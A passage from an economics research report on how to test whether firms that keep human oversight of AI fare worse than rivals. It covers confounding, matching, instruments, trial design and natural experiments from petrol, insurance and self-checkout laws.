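Estimating $\delta$ requires comparing whole markets, for example regions where most local lenders have heavy oversight with regions where few do. This takes much more data, because lenders in one region share the same economy and tend to fail together. If each region has 125 lenders and the correlation between their failures is 0.02, the comparison needs $1 + 124\times0.02$, or about 3.5, times as many failures. An equivalence test would then need about 2,400 exits instead of 688. Comparing regions also works only if lenders compete locally,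 because there may be just one market to observe when every lender serves the whole country online.

Interference can also hide a disadvantage of light oversight. If an unchecked model at one lender causes a scandal, borrowers may lose trust in every lender that uses similar software, including those that check it carefully. This raises the hazard for firms with heavy oversight too, so the two groups' hazards differ less than they would if borrowers could tell the lenders apart.

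### Advantages that fade as AI spreads

The effect of automation on market share may depend on how many competitors have already automated. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a draft paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models an economy in which firms differ in productivity and must pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. Large, productive firms adopt first because they can spread the cost over more sales. As AI gets cheaper, these early adopters use more of it and take market share from other firms. Eventually adoption becomes worthwhile for smaller firms too, and they win back some of the market. In the model, industry concentration, measured by the share of sales going to the largest 10% of firms, therefore rises and then falls.

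In the model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. Since about 18% of US firms now do, Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall as AI spreads further. But when they set the model's parameters, they tried to match the 18% figure and reached only 15.2%, which puts their simulated economy almost at the peak. A modest change in the parameters could put the United States before the peak, where wider AI use would still raise concentration.

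Firooz and colleagues' data are consistent with a change over time in the link between AI adoption and market concentration. They measured adoption by job advertisements that mention AI skills, and concentration by the sales of listed companies in just under 90 industries. Between 2010 and 2018, when an industry's AI job advertising grew by one standard deviation more than average, growth in its largest firm's market share was about 8 percentage points higher. Between 2019 and 2025 the difference was 0.1 points, with a standard error of 1.3. Price markups, however, rose more in industries with more AI in both periods, so the weaker link to concentration didn't come with lower profit margins. They present all these results as correlations.

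If the model is right, two careful studies of automation could reach different results because they cover different periods. A study of the early years would find that automated firms take market share from the rest, while a later one could find the same firms losing share to smaller adopters. Neither result would show whether human oversight had helped or harmed firms, because the model produces both without including oversight. The model also leaves out failure, since the number of goods-producing firms is fixed and the "entry" that reduces concentration is existing firms starting to use AI.

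Oversight may also have fixed costs. A monitoring team that costs $500,000 a year adds 50 cents to each decision at a lender that makes a million decisions a year, but $50 at one that makes 10,000. Large lenders could then afford both heavy automation and heavy oversight, and their growth would raise the industry's average oversight. A researcher who didn't adjust for size might conclude that customers reward careful checking, when the lenders grew because of their scale.

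### New firms that start with AI

New firms can also change how much human oversight an industry keeps. In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) compared US industries before and after generative AI became widely available in late 2022. They ranked industries by how often people used the AI model Claude for the tasks that workers in those industries perform. In industries above the median, the number of new firms rose by over 20% more than in the others. The results were similar whether they counted conversations in which Claude did a task with little human involvement or those in which it worked with a person.

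The increase in new firms came entirely from firms that started below the median size for their industry. In a separate sample of technology start-ups, those in more exposed fields had almost 25% fewer employees at the end of their founding year than the earlier pattern would predict, and their staff worked in fewer distinct occupations. Total employment at firms less than two years old still rose by 7.4% in the more exposed industries, while employment at older firms showed no significant change. So far there is little sign that the new firms are shrinking established ones, although Bena and colleagues measured jobs, not sales.

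Many small entrants would therefore have little immediate effect on an industry's average oversight. Suppose new lenders normally take 2% of the market each year and have an oversight score of 0.1, compared with an average of 0.5. Entry then lowers the average by 0.0080 a year. If the entrants' share grows by 7.4%, in line with employment, to about 2.15%, the annual decline becomes 0.0086. Entry would matter much more if these firms survived and grew to the size of their established rivals, but Bena and colleagues don't follow them that far.

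They also do not measure oversight, and a small staff is an unreliable sign of it. A founder who works alone has no separate reviewer but may read every message the software sends. About 95% of start-ups whose products depend on generative AI rely to a meaningful or high degree on models from outside suppliers, so a fault in one widely used model could harm many of them at once.

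## Separating the effect of automation from the kind of firm that automates

Firms choose how much to automate and how closely to check their machines, and the reasons for those choices often also affect survival. Economists call this endogenous adoption. A well-run bank may buy a lending model early, audit it carefully and survive a recession, but it might have survived without the model. The arrows in the diagram show which things affect which others.

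```
        Management quality, demand, cash
          |              |             |
          v              v             v
     Automation --> Oversight --> Survival
          |                            ^
          +----------------------------+
```

Testing the claim about competition requires estimating the separate effects of oversight and automation on survival. Management quality, demand and cash are confounders because they affect both a firm's practices and its survival. They would make automation and survival correlate even if automation had no effect on survival.

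In a hypothetical group of 1,000 lenders, half are strong, with a yearly exit hazard of 4%, and half are weak, with a hazard of 12%. Automation changes neither hazard, but 60% of the strong lenders can afford to automate and do so, compared with 20% of the weak ones. In a year, 24 of the 400 automated lenders exit (6%), as do 56 of the other 600 (9.3%). The hazard ratio is 0.64, close to the roughly 0.7 implied by Jensen and Musick's data on American plants for heavy users of technology.

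Oversight can appear to protect firms if failing firms cut it to save money. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 lenders have heavy oversight and 500 have light oversight. In each group, a tenth of the lenders are short of cash and have a 30% hazard of failure, while the rest have a 4% hazard, so the two groups fail at the same rate. Then 50 of the lenders short of cash in the heavy group dismiss their reviewers and move to the light group. The heavy group's hazard drops to 5.4%, the light group's rises to 8.7%, and the ratio of heavy to light becomes 0.62. Even if heavy oversight actually multiplied the hazard by 1.25, the measured ratio would be about 0.77, and oversight would still appear to help. Classifying firms by their oversight in the previous year helps only if the cuts come within a year of failure.

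Both biases can also work in the opposite direction. A struggling firm may automate in a hurry to cut its wage bill, which makes automation look dangerous. A firm with more orders than it can handle may stop checking automated work because its staff have no time. Strong demand also keeps that firm alive, which makes light oversight look safe. Nobody can tell from the size of a correlation which of these biases is largest.

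The model should control for the cash a firm had before it set its level of oversight, but not for its cash afterwards, because reviewers' salaries reduce that later cash, and this is the main way Kulveit and Hendrycks expect oversight to hurt a firm. In yearly data, each year's cash is both a result of last year's reviewing and a reason for next year's. A researcher can handle this by estimating, for each firm and year, how likely a firm with that history was to have the oversight it had, then giving more weight to firms whose choice was unusual given their history.

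### Spanish and French robots

The Spanish manufacturing survey is good evidence that stronger firms automate first. Koch and colleagues studied 4,446 firms that had no robots when they joined the survey, of which 644 (about 15%) later adopted them. A firm whose initial output was one standard deviation higher was 7 percentage points more likely to adopt, a large difference relative to that 15%. Exporters were 3 to 5 points more likely to adopt than other firms of the same size. But adopters weren't stronger in every way. Among firms of the same size, those with a larger share of highly educated staff were less likely to adopt.

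In France, differences between the firms that chose to adopt robots and those that didn't may even have made a negative effect on employment look positive. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, followed 57,110 manufacturers from 1994 to 2013, 859 of which imported industrial robots. After its first import, an adopter had about 11% more employees than its own past and its industry's trend would predict. But adopters had already been growing faster than other firms for five years before they bought a robot, and their lead in employment growth faded afterwards. Bonfiglioli and colleagues explain this by demand, since a firm whose orders surge will hire people and buy machines at the same time.

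To get around the firm's own choice, they calculated how exposed each firm was to robots whether or not it bought any:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{robot intensity of other firms in its industry} \times \text{share of its 1994 jobs that robots could do}$$

More exposed firms lost jobs relative to less exposed ones. Moving from an industry with few robots (the 25th percentile) to one with many (the 75th) lowered annual employment growth by 0.36 percentage points more in firms with many replaceable jobs than in firms with few. Exposed firms also raised value added per worker, and more of them later imported robots.

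The early growth of the adopters is convincing evidence that the simple correlation is misleading, but the evidence that robots themselves reduced employment is weaker. Only 576 of the 36,584 firms in this analysis ever imported a robot, and when Bonfiglioli and colleagues dropped them, the effect on employment was the same. They count this as confirmation, because exposed firms could have bought robots from dealers in France, and import records miss those purchases. But it could equally mean that firms with many welders and packers were shrinking for some other reason, such as foreign competition. The effect was also no longer statistically significant when they used American robot stocks to rate the industries, or when they counted a broader class of lifting and welding machines.

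The employment figures from both countries are weak evidence about survival. A firm that cuts staff while raising output per worker may be more likely to survive than before. Bonfiglioli and colleagues also measured growth only up to the last year in which a firm appears, so their figures include a firm's growth before closing but not the closure itself.

### Matching firms that looked alike beforehand

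The simplest remedy is to compare each adopter with a firm that looked the same before adoption. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, did this for 13,331 listed companies worldwide. They used a language model to read the companies' earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, and counted a company as an adopter once it described using AI in two consecutive quarters. Before adoption, the 2,756 adopters were about 0.5 standard deviations larger in log employment, but only about 0.2 larger in revenue and 0.15 in assets.

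Rice and Guerrini estimated each company's propensity score, which is its probability of adopting given its size, margins, debt and recent growth. They paired each adopter with a company in the same sector and quarter that had nearly the same score and never adopted. After pairing, no characteristic differed by more than 0.1 standard deviations. Adopters had started out larger than other companies, but their sales and employment then grew about one percentage point a year more slowly than their partners' did.

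Only 1,296 adopters, fewer than half, were paired with a company that never adopted. Companies that were almost certain to adopt had few counterparts among the non-adopters, so the result probably leaves out many of the most enthusiastic users. A survival study would face the same limit and should describe the firms it drops.

Matching works if, among firms with the same recorded characteristics, adoption is unrelated to anything else that affects survival. Rice and Guerrini point out that this could fail if a company is already planning to restructure when it starts telling investors about AI. Balance on the matched characteristics is no evidence against such a plan. A better check is to compare the firms on an outcome that management affects but the practice under study can't. If firms with heavy oversight of their AI also have fewer injuries in warehouses where no AI runs, the matched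 groups probably still differ in management quality.

In a study of survival, the partner should be a firm that had not adopted by the matching date, whatever it did later. Choosing only partners that never adopt relies on information from after that date, which is immortal time bias again. Suppose 1,000 lenders have not adopted AI on the matching date, all lenders have a hazard of 10%, and 100 exit in the first year. Half of the remaining 900 then adopt. The lenders that "never adopted" are the 100 that exited and the 450 that survived without adopting, so their first-year hazard appears to be 18%.

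### Event studies when firms adopt at different times

An event study compares outcomes in the years before and after each firm automates with outcomes at firms that have not automated. This removes the effect of fixed differences between firms, such as a better location. It relies on parallel trends, meaning that outcomes in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without automation.

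Firms usually automate at different times, and a conventional regression then uses early adopters as part of the comparison group for later ones. Suppose firm A automates in 2022 and firm B in 2024, and automation raises sales growth by 2 percentage points in every year after adoption. In 2025 it raises both firms' growth equally, so comparing B's growth with A's gives an estimated effect of zero.

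Acharya, Shao and Xu avoid this problem in *AI and Productivity* with a stacked design. They used records of when about 2,600 listed American companies installed AI products. For each calendar year, they built a dataset of the companies that first adopted AI that year and those that had not yet adopted it. They then stacked the datasets and estimated one average effect. Adopters went on to file more patents, an increase that began only after adoption, and their productivity rose by about 9% relative to non-adopters.

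Acharya and colleagues also assigned adoption dates to companies at random, and found no increase in patents at these fictitious adopters. They take this as evidence that selection doesn't explain their result, but the test would come out the same way however strong the selection was among real adopters, because the fictitious ones were picked at random. Koch and colleagues ran a more useful placebo test on the 5% of Spanish non-adopters whose characteristics made them most likely to adopt, and found none of the investment surge that real adopters had.

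Researchers usually test for parallel trends by looking for an "effect" before adoption. In the Spanish data, firms that would have robots four years later already had about 7% more output than expected. When Koch and colleagues reweighted the firms to make adopters and non-adopters similar, this early difference was no longer statistically significant, and they concluded that they had dealt with selection reasonably well. But the estimate rose slightly, from 0.073 to 0.075, and lost significance only because its margin of error grew. A researcher should report how large an early difference the data can rule out, and compare that with the effect claimed for adoption, which in Spain was an output gain of nearly 25% within four years.

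Researchers cannot compare the exit rates of adopters and non-adopters before adoption, because a firm that adopted in 2024 was still in business in 2023, and adopters therefore have an exit hazard of exactly zero in every year before they adopt. Researchers have to look instead for earlier differences in warning signs such as credit ratings, late payments to suppliers or cash reserves. No test of earlier years can detect a shock that coincides with adoption, such as a new chief executive who buys AI and renegotiates the firm's debt in the same month.

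### Exposure fixed before the technology existed

When a technology arrives suddenly, researchers can compare firms by how much they could have used it, regardless of who adopted it. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) did this with 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021. It measured the share of each start-up's work that generative AI could do, based on the jobs its staff held. It used jobs from the three months before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so founders could not have chosen them with ChatGPT in mind.

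After the release, employment at a start-up whose work was fully exposed fell by an estimated 7.5% relative to one with no exposure. At the average exposure of 31%, this estimate implies a fall of about 2.4%. Exposed start-ups also became more likely to have high sales and to raise venture capital, so here too a shrinking staff did not indicate approaching failure.

This design works only if nothing else hurt exposed firms more at the same time. Rising interest rates and shrinking venture funding could have done so in late 2022. Gupta and colleagues found no difference in trend before the release. The fall in employment remained when they excluded technology industries, excluded venture-funded start-ups, and controlled for work that people can do remotely or abroad. They also checked that exposure predicted actual use, and found that the share of job advertisements mentioning generative AI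 rose by 1.4 percentage points more at fully exposed start-ups.

A survival study could use most of this design, but it would need to score every firm in a 2018 cohort by its 2018 staff. Gupta and colleagues needed each start-up's staff list from autumn 2022, so start-ups that had already closed have no exposure score, and nobody can check whether exposed start-ups were failing more often before ChatGPT's release. With 2018 scores, researchers could check whether exposed firms already had a higher hazard of closing in 2019 and 2021, which the release couldn't have caused.

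The result would be the average effect of exposure to the technology, across both firms that automated and firms that ignored it. It would also cover only automation, not oversight. To study oversight this way, a researcher needs something fixed before the release that made some firms check more than others. One candidate is the number of experienced reviewers already on the payroll, but firms with more reviewers may be more cautious about everything, including debt.

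### Instruments

Since an instrument should affect survival only by shifting automation, the simplest estimate divides one difference by another:

$$\text{effect of automating} = \frac{\text{difference in exit rates between firms with and without the instrument}}{\text{difference in the share that automate}}$$

Acharya and colleagues use companies' hiring ties in 2010 to universities strong in AI research. Companies with such ties could recruit AI specialists more easily once the technology took off, and were more likely to adopt it. But these universities may also supply good engineers and managers, who help a company in many ways. Acharya and colleagues therefore control for ties to the ten most prestigious universities, and their results for patents still hold.

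The division magnifies the bias from small violations. Suppose the ties raise the share of companies that automate by 5 percentage points, and also lower five-year exit by 1 point because the graduates are good. The estimate is then off by 0.01/0.05, or 20 percentage points, so automation would appear to lower exit by 20 points even if it had no effect. A similar problem may have inflated the 44% productivity loss that McElheran and colleagues estimated for AI in American factories. Their instrument was a reported lack of AI expertise, and plants that lack such expertise may differ from others in more than their use of AI.

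Researchers can first check whether the instrument clearly shifts automation. They can then check for other effects on survival by looking at a time or place where the technology wasn't available. If companies with university ties were more likely to survive in the 1990s, when hardly any company could buy AI, those ties affect survival by some other route. Passing this second check doesn't prove that an instrument is sound, since the other route may be new.

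Organizations choose both how much to automate and how much human oversight to keep, so separating the effects of the two requires at least two instruments that shift them in different proportions. Estimating how they interact requires a third. No known study has an instrument for the oversight people actually exercise, although changes in the law may provide some.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

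A researcher who has run out of remedies can still calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain the result. Let $a$ be how many times more common some hidden trait is in one group of firms than in the other, and $b$ how many times it multiplies the risk of failure. Even in the worst case, the trait can create a false risk ratio of no more than

$$\frac{ab}{a+b-1}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the smallest value that could fully explain an observed risk ratio $RR$ above 1 is

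$$RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

For Jensen and Musick's plants, the risk ratio between low-tech and high-tech plants was 29/21, or about 1.37, and the formula gives 2.1. Poor management could account for the whole difference if, after allowing for size and industry, it was 2.1 times as common in low-tech plants and made failure 2.1 times as likely. That seems quite possible. In the example of strong and weak lenders, weakness was 2.7 times as common among the lenders that did not automate and tripled their hazard. For a ratio of 1.25, the smallest penalty on oversight worth detecting in this kind of study, the formula gives only 1.8.

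As a benchmark for these numbers, the researcher can calculate $a$ and $b$ for recorded traits, such as a weak credit rating or a recent loss, and ask whether a hidden trait is likely to be stronger. If a weak rating is 1.5 times as common in one group and doubles the risk of failure, it could create a ratio of at most 1.2, so a hidden trait of the same strength couldn't explain a ratio of 1.37. The calculation doesn't test whether the hidden trait exists, and several moderate traits together can have as large an effect as one strong trait.

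Researchers should apply the same formula to a result of "no effect", because a confounder can mask a real penalty as easily as create a false one. In the example of lenders that dismissed their reviewers, a cash shortage alone changed the ratio from 1.25 to 0.77.

### Why firm fixed effects fit badly

Economists often account for unmeasured management quality by giving each firm its own baseline, called a firm fixed effect, so that the estimate comes from changes within each firm. This works for sales or employment, which can be measured every year, but not for exit, which happens only once and ends the firm's record.

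In the earlier cohort where automation had no effect, the adopters had no exits in the 1,093 firm-years before adoption and 99 exits in the 988 afterwards. Comparing each firm with its own past would therefore make automation appear to cause exit. A logistic model with firm fixed effects drops the firms that never exit. The remaining firms always exit in their last year, when any firm that has ever automated is automated, so the estimated effect of automation grows without limit. Anything else that tends to rise over time, including a firm's age, will also appear to cause exit.

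Koch and colleagues estimated market exit with firm fixed effects to see whether firms without robots close more often as robots spread through their industry. They report significantly higher exit rates in their introduction but call the evidence weak in their results section. A hazard model would be a better basis for either conclusion.

A researcher can instead include each firm's record before adoption, such as its past profits and growth, as a rough measure of management. Another option is to compare plants or branches with the same owner, since they share a head office and often a bank account. A chain that closes 12 of 80 branches provides 12 exits under one management. But plants in the same company also affect each other. Using their instrument, McElheran and colleagues estimated that plants without AI were about 40% more productive per worker if their company used AI elsewhere.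 Comparing sister plants would miss any benefit they share.

### What random assignment has shown

If firms are chosen at random to get help with AI, management quality, demand and cash can't explain later differences between the groups, except by chance. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports such an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, a summary from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every start-up in the ten-week programme received credits for AI models and technical training, so access was not randomized. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general business topics.

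The start-ups that saw the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the other group, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue. They wanted about 40% less outside capital, and no more staff than the other group.

The gains in revenue were largest at the 90th percentile and above. If 90 of every 100 start-ups earned $10,000 in both groups, and the top ten earned $50,000 each without the cases and $176,000 each with them, average revenue would be 1.9 times as high with the cases, even though nine in ten start-ups earned the same. The start-ups closest to closing are at the bottom of the distribution. Needing less capital could help them, but Kim and colleagues' reported results do not include closures.

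*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya, some of whom got an AI business adviser built on GPT-4. (A later summary from the HBS AI Institute puts the number of entrepreneurs at over 300.) The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs who were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who were doing well may have gained more than 15%.

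Otis and colleagues found no sign that the two groups asked different questions or got different advice, but the groups differed in which advice they acted on. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to human oversight, because the adviser could not carry out anything itself and a person decided on every suggestion. Some businesses were still worse off. Having a person approve each step protects a firm only if that person can tell good output from bad. The experiment also suggests that an average effect near zero can hide harm to the firms most likely to fail.

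### A trial of oversight itself

An experiment on oversight could borrow the structure of the start-up programme. Every firm in it would already use AI for the same kind of decision, such as paying supplier invoices or granting small refunds, and the random part would be the help it gets with human review. Before assignment, an auditor plants errors at each firm to measure how many its staff catch and correct. The researcher sorts firms into blocks with similar size, age, credit rating and automation degree, and within each block assigns them by lot to one of three offers:

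| Offer | What the advisers do |
|---|---|
| Strengthen review | Send the riskiest decisions to a person, give reviewers time and practice with planted errors, and name an employee who can halt the system without permission |
| Remove review | Find checks that rarely change a decision and help the firm drop them, or replace them with occasional audits |
| Unrelated help | Spend the same number of hours on bookkeeping or recruitment |

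The trial includes the third offer because any free consulting might help a firm survive. Advisers must not change the AI, because if they improve the model while reorganizing the checks, the trial will measure both changes at once. Where firms compete for the same local customers, all the firms in a town should get the same offer, because one firm may gain by taking business from another.

Firms may refuse the help or accept it and change nothing. The main analysis should still compare all firms by the offer they received, because firms that follow advice are likely to be better managed. A second audit after six months measures how much the offers changed the oversight firms actually exercise. The offer can then serve as an instrumental variable for estimating the effect of oversight on survival, provided that it affected survival only by changing oversight.

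Sample size is the greatest obstacle. If 8% of firms exit each year, there would be about 114 exits in a three-year trial with the same number of firms as the start-up experiment. With two equal groups and full cooperation, that trial could reliably detect only a hazard ratio of about 0.59 or lower. Detecting a ratio of 0.8 takes 631 exits, or about 2,850 firms. If only 40% of firms change their practice because of the offer, the ratio between the groups rises from 0.8 to about 0.91, and the trial needs roughly 17,800 firms, which nobody is likely to fund. A realistic trial would have a few hundred firms and measure what comes before failure, including losses from uncorrected errors, the cost of reviewing, delays, customers lost and cash in hand. Exits would be a secondary result, which researchers could pool across several trials.

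The trial is ethically difficult because the people most at risk, such as customers whose refunds the software wrongly refuses, haven't agreed to take part, even if the firm has consented to weaker checks. The "remove" offer should cover only decisions that are cheap and easy to reverse, and only checks that caught almost nothing in the first audit. Any customer should be able to have a person review a decision, and the firm should compensate those harmed by an error. An independent board should see the error counts every month and be able to restore the checks at once. Legal duties to review decisions stay in force, which excludes many decisions about credit, health and employment. Reviewers' jobs also need protection, at least for the length of the trial.

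A trial could reduce the harm by recruiting firms that had already decided to cut their checks and randomizing the date. Half would cut now and half in two years, so the trial would expose people only to risks that the firms were about to create anyway. But the comparison would last only two years and cover only firms that wanted less review.

These protections also limit what the trial can test. Oversight probably matters most for decisions where an error would be serious and hard to undo, and no ethics board should let a researcher remove oversight from those decisions. For them, a trial can compare stronger review with existing practice, but not with no review.

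Following the firms for a long time costs little if they agree at the start to let researchers link them to the business register. Their exits will then remain visible for ten years or more, even after they stop answering questionnaires. The follow-up needs to be long because the benefit of checking may come in only one bad year out of twenty. Researchers should repeat the audits in the third and fifth years, since firms that strengthened their checks may let them lapse and firms in the comparison group may adopt similar ones. Without those audits, a finding that the groups survived equally well might mean only that they had ended up doing similar amounts of checking.

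## Using laws that require or remove human review

Legislatures can order companies to add or remove human checks on serious decisions, which researchers can't do. Since 2025 a growing number of American states have required that a clinician, rather than software, make any decision by a health insurer to refuse to cover treatment. Oregon has instead relaxed a staffing rule, so petrol stations no longer need an attendant at every pump. Researchers can use such a law as a natural experiment if it changes what some firms do and leaves similar firms unaffected.

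The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. If the exit rate rises from 5% to 7% where a law applies and from 5% to 6% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the law is an increase of 1 percentage point. The method assumes that without the law both groups would have changed by the same amount.

A law can be used to test the claim about competition only if it changes the oversight people actually exercise, not just firms' written policies. It has to apply to some competitors but not others. It also has to take effect on a date that firms did not choose, because they may lobby for a rule when it suits them.

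To test the claim, a law must require review at some firms but not at their competitors. If every lender in a state must review its software's decisions, comparing that state with another measures only the shared cost of oversight, which is $\beta+\delta$ in the earlier model of rivals' oversight. The claim is about $\beta$ alone, the cost to a firm whose rivals have no reviewers.

### Petrol stations with compulsory attendants

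Bans on self-service petrol have the longest record. In 1968, 23 American states had one, and by 1992 only New Jersey and Oregon did. Johnson and Romeo (2000), in *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market*, estimated the effects of those two bans by predicting how much self-service petrol the states would have sold without them. Retail margins were 3 to 5 cents a gallon higher under the bans, and fewer stations had combined with convenience stores. The bans did little to protect smaller stations, although their supporters had wanted them to.

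Every station in these states had to employ attendants, so none lost drivers to a cheaper self-service station, and drivers paid at least part of the attendants' wages. The margins therefore measure the cost of a rule that applies to every station, and can't show what happens to a station that keeps its attendants when its neighbour doesn't. *Fill'er Up* (Scott 2007) is more favourable to the bans and suggests that they may bring social and economic benefits without raising the price of petrol.

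Oregon's partial repeal allows a cleaner comparison. From January 2018, stations in counties with fewer than 40,000 people could offer self-service. *Self‐service bans and gasoline prices* (Melo 2024) compares these counties with larger ones. According to Melo's summary for the Cato Institute, he used daily prices that drivers reported to a mobile app from 2016 to 2019, and found that the repeal lowered prices by 4.4 cents a gallon. That is close to Johnson and Romeo's estimate but far below the 15 cents or more that a former head of New Jersey's petrol retailers' association expected from a repeal there. Managers' own estimates of what a staffing rule costs them may therefore be poor evidence.

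Melo's estimate of 4.4 cents may be too low, because some of the affected counties may have been partly free of the ban during his "before" period. Oregon had already begun to allow self-service in certain rural areas in 2016, according to CSP Daily News. Melo studied prices, but a researcher could make the same comparison with station closures from the business register.

A repeal suits the claim better than a ban in one respect. After 2018, a rural station could keep its attendants while a competitor dismissed them, which is the situation Kulveit and Hendrycks have in mind. But owners decided which stations kept attendants, so comparing the two groups again has all the problems of endogenous adoption. The county rule alone identifies only the average effect of allowing stations to dismiss attendants.

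Later changes in Oregon are less useful. The state legalized self-service gas everywhere in 2023, but it still requires full service in some areas, at the same price, and relies on complaints to enforce the new law, according to Land Line's *Oregon authorizes self-serve gas throughout state*. New Jersey still bans self-service, with fines of up to $250 for a first offence, according to Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The odd staying power of NJ filling station attendants* (2026).

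New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol fails the condition about dates. In the late 1940s, Irving Reingold began selling cheaper petrol in Hackensack to drivers who filled their own tanks. Competing stations with attendants lost customers and tried to intimidate him. When that failed, they jointly proposed the ban to get rid of the competition, and it took effect in 1949, according to The Conversation's *Why Jersey girls and guys still don’t pump their own gas*. A study that assumed the ban's date was unrelated to how the stations were doing would probably compare a troubled industry with a healthy one.

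Gas station attendants don't oversee automated decisions. Self-service mostly moves work from employees to drivers, although New Jersey justifies its ban on self-service gas by the need for control over a fire hazard. These studies are evidence about compulsory staffing and apply to oversight only by analogy.

### Doctors and insurers' refusals

Laws on health insurers cover the kind of oversight this test concerns. *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (California Legislature, 2024), in effect since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make that decision after considering the patient's history and the recommendation of the provider who requested the care. The regulator can fine a health plan for each failure and must report on compliance after its periodic on-site surveys.

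SB 1120 may have changed practice very little. According to the bill's summary, existing law already allowed a licensed clinician to approve or deny coverage requests. Cigna's doctors also signed refusals before the law, and the dispute is about whether they read them. SB 1120 specifies more of what a clinician must consider, but only measurements of actual reviews could show whether doctors now spend longer on each case.

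A ban on refusals by AI may also affect few insurers. In a 2025 survey of 93 insurance companies by the national association of insurance regulators, 68% of those selling individual medical cover said they used or were exploring AI to approve treatment in advance, but only 12% said the same about refusing it, according to Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026). If the answers are accurate, a ban would not affect about seven in eight of these insurers. However, insurers may have left simpler software out of their answers. Cigna says its PXDX system is not AI, but California's law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool".

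Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on the subject in 2025, and RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven more states that followed in 2026:

| State | Starts | Main duty concerning people or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 11 June 2026 | Only a licensed clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary |
| Iowa | 1 July 2026 | AI may do the first review, but a qualified reviewer makes the final decision |
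| Alabama | 1 October 2026 | Insurers disclose their use of AI and certify each year that they monitor its accuracy |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | A qualified professional reviews a refusal before it goes out |
| Georgia | 1 January 2027 | A licensed provider reviews and approves each refusal |
| Utah | 1 January 2027 | Refusals rest on a reviewer's independent medical judgment, and insurers publish their refusal rates |
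| Illinois | 1 January 2028 | A person reviews each decision to pay a claim at a lower rate than billed |

It helps researchers that the laws have different dates and that no single insurer chose them. The laws also impose different duties. Alabama's is mainly about disclosure and monitoring, the Texas law of 2025 bars AI from making any adverse decisions, and Maryland's is largely about what information the software must use. A variable that recorded only whether a state had an "AI insurance law" would mix laws that add human review with laws that restrict the software, so each law needs its own code for whether a person must make the decision.

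It is harder to find competitors that are exempt from the law. Within a state, these laws generally apply to all commercial insurers the state regulates. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternatives to public insurance for older Americans, are covered by federal rules instead, but those rules have also required a clinician to review refusals since January 2024. These plans therefore only show what happens when the requirement starts earlier. An insurer that sells both kinds of plan may already have used the same reviewers for both before its state passed a law.

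There are also far too few insurers to compare survival rates. At a 5% annual failure rate, the 93 insurers in the survey would have fewer than five exits a year. These laws are better suited to studying market share, or insurers' decisions to stop selling in a particular state.

### Staff beside the self-checkout

Grocery shops are more numerous, and rules on self-checkout do apply to some competitors and not others. Since September 2025, Long Beach in California has required large shops to have one employee supervising every three self-checkout stations. The rule covers food shops of more than 15,000 square feet and drug stores that also sell groceries, according to Cal Peculiarities' *Clean up at self-service checkout* (2025). A grocery of 14,000 square feet can leave its machines unattended, and so can a large one just outside the city. Comparing shops slightly above the threshold with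 shops slightly below it would come close to the comparison in the claim, because the city decided which of them had to keep staff supervising the machines.

*From Long Beach to Providence* (Rosenquist and Stilley, 2026) reports that Costa Mesa and Santa Ana adopted almost identical rules in April and June 2026, with fines of up to $1,000 per employee per day. Rhode Island's law, the first to cover a whole state, starts in January 2027 and requires one staffed till for every three self-checkout stations. It gives customers an alternative to self-checkout but doesn't require anyone to watch the machines, so a study of oversight shouldn't combine Rhode Island with the Californian cities.

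Even in Long Beach, supervision of self-checkout is aimed more at customers than at the machines' mistakes. Supporters of the ordinance argued that self-checkout increases theft and endangers workers, according to the City of Long Beach's *Grocery Store and Retail Drug Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up* (2025).

Some shops responded by switching off their self-checkouts. ABC7's *Self-checkout at some Long Beach stores closed due to new staffing ordinance* (2025) reported that, days after the ordinance took effect, the parent company of the Vons supermarkets said four of its Long Beach shops couldn't operate their self-checkouts. These shops became less automated and had no self-checkouts left to supervise. If one of them later closed, the cause might be the cost of cashiers rather than the cost of supervision. The law would still have harmed the shop, but by making it less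 automated, and a comparison that holds automation fixed would leave out that effect.

Italy's suspension of ChatGPT is an extreme case of this. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked access in the country and restored it about four weeks later. Because the order was sudden and users didn't choose its date, economists have used it to study how losing the tool affected people's work. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, roughly halved for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around the block increased. The suspension can help estimate the effect of automation on output, but it provides no information about oversight because it removed the AI without requiring anyone to check it. It was also much too short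 to bankrupt many firms.

### Duties that begin in 2027 and 2028

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". From July 2027 employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the result with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The law doesn't define "primarily relies", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out, so an employer can claim that the software was only one influence among several.

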